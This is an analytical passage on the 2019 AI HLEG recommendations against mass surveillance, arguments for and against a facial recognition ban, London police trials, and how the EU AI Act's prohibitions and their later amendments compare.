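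The first reason needs more support, because whether a less intrusive method would work is partly a question of fact, and the answer could differ between a school gate and a search for an armed suspect. The second would be decisive if every scan violated dignity, but the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, which they cite in support, wrote only that the impact of surveillance "may be so significant" as to affect people's capacity to live a dignified life.

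A ban would not remove the need for judgement either. Almost any networked camera could be used for mass surveillance, so people would dispute what the ban covers instead of whether a use is proportionate. Jakubowska and Naranjo face this problem with iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project on automated lie detection for people seeking to enter the EU. They concede that such a use would not indiscriminately process data from passers-by, but they still class it as mass surveillance because it does not target particular suspects. They also write that each deployment needs individual consideration. This weakens the claim that a ban would be simple, although deciding what a system does is still easier than judging its value.

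### The objection that regulation was premature

Industry groups criticised the Recommendations from the opposite side. In *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the British trade association techUK found many of the proposals sensible but so broad that readers could interpret them in several ways. It noted that the Group had advised against unnecessarily prescriptive regulation and then asked for new regulation of the "critical concerns" in its Guidelines. techUK wanted the Commission to wait for the results of the pilot phase, when organisations would test the Guidelines' checklist.

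Chivot (2019) took a similar view in *EU AI Recommendations Err By Doubling Down on Ethics*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. She welcomed the measures to support AI research and its commercial use, but thought the Group had missed an opportunity to propose GDPR reforms.

Waiting for the pilot made sense for rules on company procedures, such as the mandatory assessments that techUK opposed. It would have helped little with the advice on mass surveillance, because testing a checklist can show whether developers understand the questions but not whether a state should scan crowds. The complaint that the wording is too broad is harder to dismiss, since "disproportionate" and "unjustified" can be read in several ways.

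techUK also argued that the Group had overlooked existing law. Companies could not legally deploy AI that harmed people's human rights, it wrote, and data protection law already covered children, for whom the Group wanted a "clean slate" at adulthood. Here it came surprisingly close to Jakubowska and Naranjo, who also believe that the law already forbids the worst practices. They infer from continued deployments that Europe needs an explicit ban, while techUK inferred that companies needed no additional obligations. The French school case gives each side something, because the law did stop the scheme, but only after a regulator and a court had examined it. On the clean slate, techUK's objection misses the difference between a right to request deletion and deletion by default.

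### The police case

Supporters of face recognition argue that it finds people whom officers would otherwise miss. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, lists finding wanted criminals and safeguarding vulnerable people among the technology's uses on its public information page *Live Facial Recognition*. Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) quotes Mark Rowley, the force's commissioner, as saying that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals". Britain has left the EU, so the Charter and the AI Act do not govern these deployments, but two London trials are a useful test of the argument.

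| | Croydon, Metropolitan Police | Railway stations, British Transport Police |
|---|---|---|
| Length of trial | six months | six months |
| People scanned | over 470,000 | over 500,000 |
| Arrests | 173 | 0 |

SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) gives figures for Croydon, a south London borough where the police mounted cameras on lampposts and similar structures. The police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people who passed the cameras. One of the arrests led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender. These figures are real evidence that the cameras are useful, but they don't show how many of those arrested the police would have found anyway. They also provide no evidence about missing or vulnerable people, because they count only arrests.

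The station trial produced only one alert between February and July 2026, and it was false. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate in the earlier station example, half a million scans would have produced about 500 false alerts. The software produced far fewer, but the trial still caught nobody. This result doesn't show whether wanted people stayed away because of the trial, as its defenders might say, or whether hardly any used the stations to begin with.

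Fraser Sampson, formerly the UK's biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, rejects deterrence as a measure of success here. He told Carter that a shop succeeds when thieves do not come in, whereas success for police trying to catch people "means people being caught". The station trial failed by that standard, but British Transport Police extended it by four months and into London Underground stations.

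Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, wants the Metropolitan Police to stop deploying facial recognition until Parliament legislates, and cites a man whom police wrongly arrested after a match. Other critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) accuse the police of "rushing ahead" without regulation. The Metropolitan Police plans to install cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

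### Ban or balance

Supporters and opponents of the recommendation would both let the police look for a named suspect, and both reject permanent tracking of an entire population. They disagree about the cases in between, and the two London trials help to explain why.

The contrast between Croydon and the stations is the best argument for judging proportionality case by case. Similar numbers of people passed the cameras, but the results were very different, so a single rule for both would either lose the Croydon arrests or permit fruitless scanning at stations. Supporters of a ban have to accept losing those arrests or show that ordinary police work would have led to them. Jakubowska and Naranjo do neither, since they hold that no benefit could justify the intrusion.

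Those who want a ban give more weight to the police's decision to extend the station trial after it had produced no arrests. A proportionality test protects people only if somebody stops the deployments that fail it. The bodies that assess proportionality are often the ones that want the cameras, and a court may not hear a challenge until years later, when the equipment is in place and the public may have grown used to it.

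Much of the dispute is therefore about whether oversight can be trusted. People have good reason to prefer balancing if they trust an independent body to refuse permission in advance and to withdraw it when the results are poor, but good reason to prefer a ban if they expect the police to judge their own trials, even if it means losing some useful arrests. More evidence about accuracy or arrests could narrow this disagreement but not end it, because some supporters of a ban object to scanning people who are under no suspicion, even when it works and an independent judge has approved it.

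## How far the AI Act follows the recommendation

The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, prohibits specific AI practices, several of which resemble those the Group advised against in 2019, but it contains no general ban on mass surveillance. It lets police scan crowds for faces under strict conditions. The Act follows the Group's advice most closely on scoring and least closely on national security.

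### From the White Paper to the final text

The Commission set out its first ideas in a White Paper in February 2020. A draft leaked a month earlier had suggested banning face recognition in public places for three to five years. The published version dropped the ban and classed remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance by comparing their biometric data with a database) as always high-risk. The Commission also promised a debate about which circumstances, if any, could justify its use in public.

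Another draft leaked shortly before the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. It would have banned indiscriminate surveillance of the whole population, but it exempted public authorities acting under a law to protect public security. This draft was the closest the EU came to enacting the Group's recommendation on mass surveillance, though the exemption would have removed most of the ban's effect on governments.

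The published proposal prohibited four practices: harmful subliminal manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and live remote biometric identification by the police in public spaces. The first three bans were absolute, while the ban on live identification had exceptions. Slides from 2021 published by the Council of the European Union describe the list as "deliberately narrow to remain proportionate and not hinder innovation". In the impact assessment, the Commission had compared options ranging from a voluntary label to binding rules for all AI. Prohibitions were a small part of the option it preferred, which set binding rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes for the rest.

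The EU's data protection authorities thought the list far too short. In a joint opinion of June 2021, they called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in public spaces, including faces, gait and voice, no matter who used it. They also wanted to ban using biometrics to sort people by traits such as ethnicity or political orientation, nearly all emotion recognition, and every kind of social scoring.

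The European Parliament adopted much of the recommendation in its negotiating position of June 2023. It voted for a complete ban on live identification in public, and to allow identification from stored footage only for serious crimes and with a judge's permission. It also added bans on scraping facial images, predicting crime, categorising people by sensitive traits, and inferring emotions in policing, border control, workplaces and schools. National governments wanted to keep the exceptions for police. In the compromise of December 2023, Parliament gave up the complete ban on live identification but kept its four additions in narrower form. For example, the ban on inferring emotions no longer covered police or border guards.

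### The Group's advice and the Act compared

| The Group's advice in 2019 | The AI Act | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should refrain from disproportionate and mass surveillance | Bans live biometric identification by police, with exceptions; other mass surveillance is not banned as such | Partial |
| Set clear, strict rules for national security surveillance | Excludes systems used exclusively for national security | None |
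| Counter commercial surveillance | Bans building face databases by untargeted scraping; leaves most data collection to the GDPR | Slight |
| Ban mass-scale scoring | Bans social scoring by public and private bodies if it leads to certain kinds of unfair treatment | Close |
| No unjustified biometric tracking or identification | Restricts police use; classes remote identification by others as high-risk | Partial |
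| No unjustified biometric profiling | Bans emotion inference at work and in education, and inference of certain sensitive traits | Partial |
| No unjustified biometric nudging | Bans manipulation and exploitation likely to cause significant harm | Slight |
| Give children an unmonitored space and a clean slate | Bans emotion inference in schools and harmful exploitation of age; no clean slate | Slight |
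| Hold a standing dialogue on red lines | Requires regular review of the prohibitions | Partial |

The prohibitions are in Article 5, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full. Most of them prohibit a practice only in a certain setting or when it has a certain effect, so their exact conditions matter. The Commission explained its interpretation in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). This interpretation is not binding, and the EU Court of Justice has the final say, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked 28*.

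The Act prohibits social scoring, which it defines as evaluating people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. The 2021 proposal covered only public authorities, but the final text also covers companies. As an example of prohibited scoring, the Commission describes a welfare agency that estimates the risk of fraud from a spouse's nationality or a claimant's behaviour on social media. An agency that only compared declared income with tax records would probably be allowed to do so, because the data are relevant to the claim. The Group's proposed ban on mass-scale scoring was simpler, but taken literally it might have prohibited that comparison too.

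**Crime prediction.** The police may not use AI to assess a person's risk of offending "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. They may use it to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Because of the word "solely", a force could combine a profile with other evidence and argue that the ban no longer applies. The Commission also considers that the ban generally does not cover predictions about places, such as which streets burglars will target.

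**Scraping.** The AI Act bans using AI to build or expand a face recognition database by indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet or CCTV. This addresses the business model of Clearview AI, which sold police access to such a database. The ban only partly prevents states from relying on a company's mass collection, because it covers systems that build or expand a database but not an officer's search of an existing one. Data protection law may still forbid that search.

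**Emotions and sensitive traits.** The Act bans inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the Commission, a call centre may not track its employees' emotions from their voices, but it may track its customers' emotions without breaching the ban. The ban also does not cover a shop whose camera adjusts its offers to each customer's mood. Such shops have had to tell customers about the system since August 2026, and the stricter duties for high-risk systems will apply later.

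The ban on biometric categorisation covers attempts to use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. It does not cover inferences about age or health, and it exempts the categorisation of biometric data in law enforcement.

**Manipulation.** The Group objected to unjustified nudging through biometric recognition, whatever its consequences. The Act's ban on manipulation applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, materially distorts a person's behaviour by impairing their ability to decide, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A screen that sells snacks to tired commuters would not meet the harm condition. Offering an expensive loan to someone whom a camera has identified as exhausted might meet it. A separate ban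 on exploiting vulnerabilities would probably not cover the loan offer, because it applies only to vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

### Live identification by the police

The Act allows the police to identify people live in public spaces if this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

1. to search for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
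2. to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
3. to locate or identify someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country.

Police may use the technology for these purposes only if their Member State has passed a law specifying which purposes and offences qualify. A Member State may also set stricter limits or allow no use at all. Where use is allowed, the police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database.

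For each use, the police also need prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. That body must be satisfied that the use is necessary and proportionate, and limited to the time, area and people strictly necessary. In an emergency, the police may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. They must report each use to the data protection and market surveillance authorities, and may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on a match alone.

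These rules would restrict the hypothetical station camera. The police could not keep a permanent watchlist of everyone with an outstanding warrant, and people with unpaid fines could not be on it at all. The police would need to show a court why they expected to find particular suspects at that station during a particular period. But if the court agreed, the camera could still scan all 100,000 passengers. Under Article 5, the search counts as targeted because the police are looking for specific people.

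The Act adopts the narrower reading of the Group's advice, which allows governments to carry out mass surveillance if it is proportionate. It is stricter than that reading in one respect, because the legislature has already ruled out most purposes and courts cannot add to those that remain. For example, the police cannot justify using live face recognition against shoplifting by showing that it leads to many arrests.

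The prohibition also covers only law enforcement. Article 5(1)(h) does not forbid a shopping centre from identifying visitors in real time, though the centre must comply with the GDPR and, once they apply, the high-risk rules.

### Stored footage, other surveillance and national security

Police face looser rules when they identify people from recordings, which the Act calls "post-remote" identification and classes as high-risk. Under Article 26, investigators looking for a suspected or convicted person must request authorisation in advance or within 48 hours. They don't need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The offence doesn't have to carry a minimum sentence or appear on a list. The Act does forbid untargeted use with no link to a crime, criminal proceedings, a threat of a crime or a missing person.

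The Act distinguishes live from stored footage by delay, and it counts footage used after a short delay as live so that the police cannot evade the ban by waiting a few minutes. The Commission considers a delay significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. This test makes sense if the main danger is an immediate stop by an officer, but it makes less sense if the danger is a record of who attended a demonstration, since the police can compile that equally well the next day.

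Many forms of mass surveillance involve no biometric identification, and Article 5 does not prohibit most of them, such as AI analysis of everyone's phone locations or software that monitors crowd behaviour. France's law for the 2024 Olympics authorised cameras that flagged abandoned bags and unusual crowd movements, and expressly excluded face recognition. Other EU law may still apply, including the Court's rulings on bulk data.

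The largest gap is in Article 2(3). The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates them. If an intelligence service lends such a system to the police for an ordinary criminal investigation, the Act applies to that use. But the service can scan a crowd for national security purposes without following Article 5. The exclusion does not make this surveillance lawful, because national law and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply. However, the EU declined to write the "clear, strict rules" that the Group had wanted in this area.

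### The position in late 2026

The original eight prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, left them unchanged and added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Parliament had approved the regulation by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The new bans took effect on 2 December, and the European Commission's *AI Act* counts them as a single ninth prohibition.

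The delays in the omnibus matter more for surveillance. The duties for high-risk systems in areas such as biometrics and policing were due to begin in August 2026 and will now begin in December 2027. They include the authorisation rule for stored footage and the ban on untargeted searches. A system already in use by that date generally comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly, but public authorities must make their existing systems comply by August 2030. A police force that installs retrospective face recognition in 2027 could therefore use it for about three years before the Act required a court's authorisation, although the data protection directive for law enforcement already allows such use only when strictly necessary.

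The delay also leaves a gap in the rules on live identification. Article 5 already requires police to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment "as provided for in Article 27", but Article 27 does not apply until December 2027.

Hungary has provided the hardest test so far. In March 2025, its parliament banned assemblies that breached the country's "child protection" law, which restricted the depiction of homosexuality. This gave the police grounds to ban Pride marches. Parliament also let the police use face recognition to identify people who committed minor offences, including attending a banned march, which carried a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500).

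The police would clearly breach Article 5 if they identified marchers live, because attending a march is not among the three permitted purposes. The ban on live identification would not apply if they compared recordings with a database afterwards, but digital rights groups argued that the Hungarian system could work quickly enough to count as live. The rule on stored footage also has a weakness, because a state that makes attendance an offence can present everyone in the crowd as a suspect and call a search of all their faces targeted. The Group's April 2019 Guidelines had the same weakness, since they too deferred to existing law.

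The march in Budapest went ahead in June 2025, and prosecutors later charged the city's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, with organising it. Human Rights Watch's *Hungarian Prosecutors Drop Pride-Related Charges* (2026) reports that they dropped the case on 4 June 2026, along with one against an activist in Pécs. Their reason was unrelated to the AI Act: the EU Court of Justice had found that the child protection law breached EU law in several respects, so the conduct in the indictment was no longer a crime, according to HVG's *Ejtették a vádat Karácsony Gergely ellen a Pride megszervezése miatt* (2026).

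Euronews reported in *Hungary moves to amend controversial child protection law* (2026) that the new government moved to amend that law in September, and in *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026) that MPs voted in October to remove its anti-LGBTQ+ provisions. This removes the legal ground for banning Pride, but the power to use face recognition for minor offences is separate.

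Other governments have been considering how to use the exceptions. In 2025, for instance, Sweden's government proposed a law on live face recognition by the police. In a country without such a law, the police are not allowed to use live face recognition at all, so the Act's practical effect depends largely on national parliaments.

Enforcement has been slow. A year after the prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls supervision "highly fragmented and decentralized". The Commission and national authorities began a wider phase of enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). A company that breaches a prohibition can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but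 each Member State decides whether its public authorities can be fined.

Even a clear prohibition takes work to enforce. Germany's designated regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment, which supporters of bans had hoped to avoid.

### The evidence of influence

Recitals 7 and 27 of the Act cite the Group's Guidelines, but neither mentions the Recommendations or concerns the prohibitions. Recitals explain a law and do not create duties. *Recital 7*, on the European Commission's site, says that the rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account. *Recital 27*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, recalls the Guidelines' seven ethical principles, which include human oversight, privacy and transparency.

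In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal, the Commission described the requirements for high-risk systems as derived from the Group's Guidelines, which organisations had tested in a pilot phase. This is also good evidence of the Group's influence, because the Commission was explaining the origin of its own draft. The Act's requirements on human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency closely follow the Group's principles, which is consistent with the Commission's account.

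The case that the Group influenced the Act's prohibitions rests mostly on similarity and timing, and is strongest for social scoring. The Group called for a ban in June 2019, in advice the Commission had requested, and the Commission proposed one less than two years later. The Act also addresses "critical concerns" that the Group listed in 2018. It restricts remote identification, requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and bans social scoring. But many Europeans were already alarmed by reports of China's social credit system, and the Commission could well have proposed a ban on scoring without the Group.

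The case that the Group's advice shaped the Act is weaker for biometric profiling. The Commission's first proposal did not include the bans on emotion inference, biometric categorisation and scraping, which would be expected there if the advice had been decisive. Parliament added them two years later, after the data protection authorities had called for bans on the first two and several national regulators had acted against Clearview AI under the GDPR. Campaigners had also spent years lobbying for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, and in October 2021 Parliament itself had voted for limits on police face recognition, predictive policing and private face databases.

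Lawmakers seem to have taken the Act's conditions for live identification from the case law of the Court of Justice, though the Group may have helped to put surveillance on the agenda. The Act's phrase "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable" terrorist threat closely resembles the test in *La Quadrature du Net*, the 2020 judgment on bulk data retention. According to its recitals, live identification can create a feeling of constant surveillance, and the Court had raised a similar concern about phone records in *Digital Rights Ireland*. The requirement of prior review by a court or independent body is also familiar from the Court's case law.

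The Group's ideas could still have passed into the Act without a citation, because Commission officials worked with the Group for two years and some members later campaigned for stronger rules. But the documented influence is on how developers must build and test high-risk systems, including those the police use, rather than on whether the police may scan a crowd.
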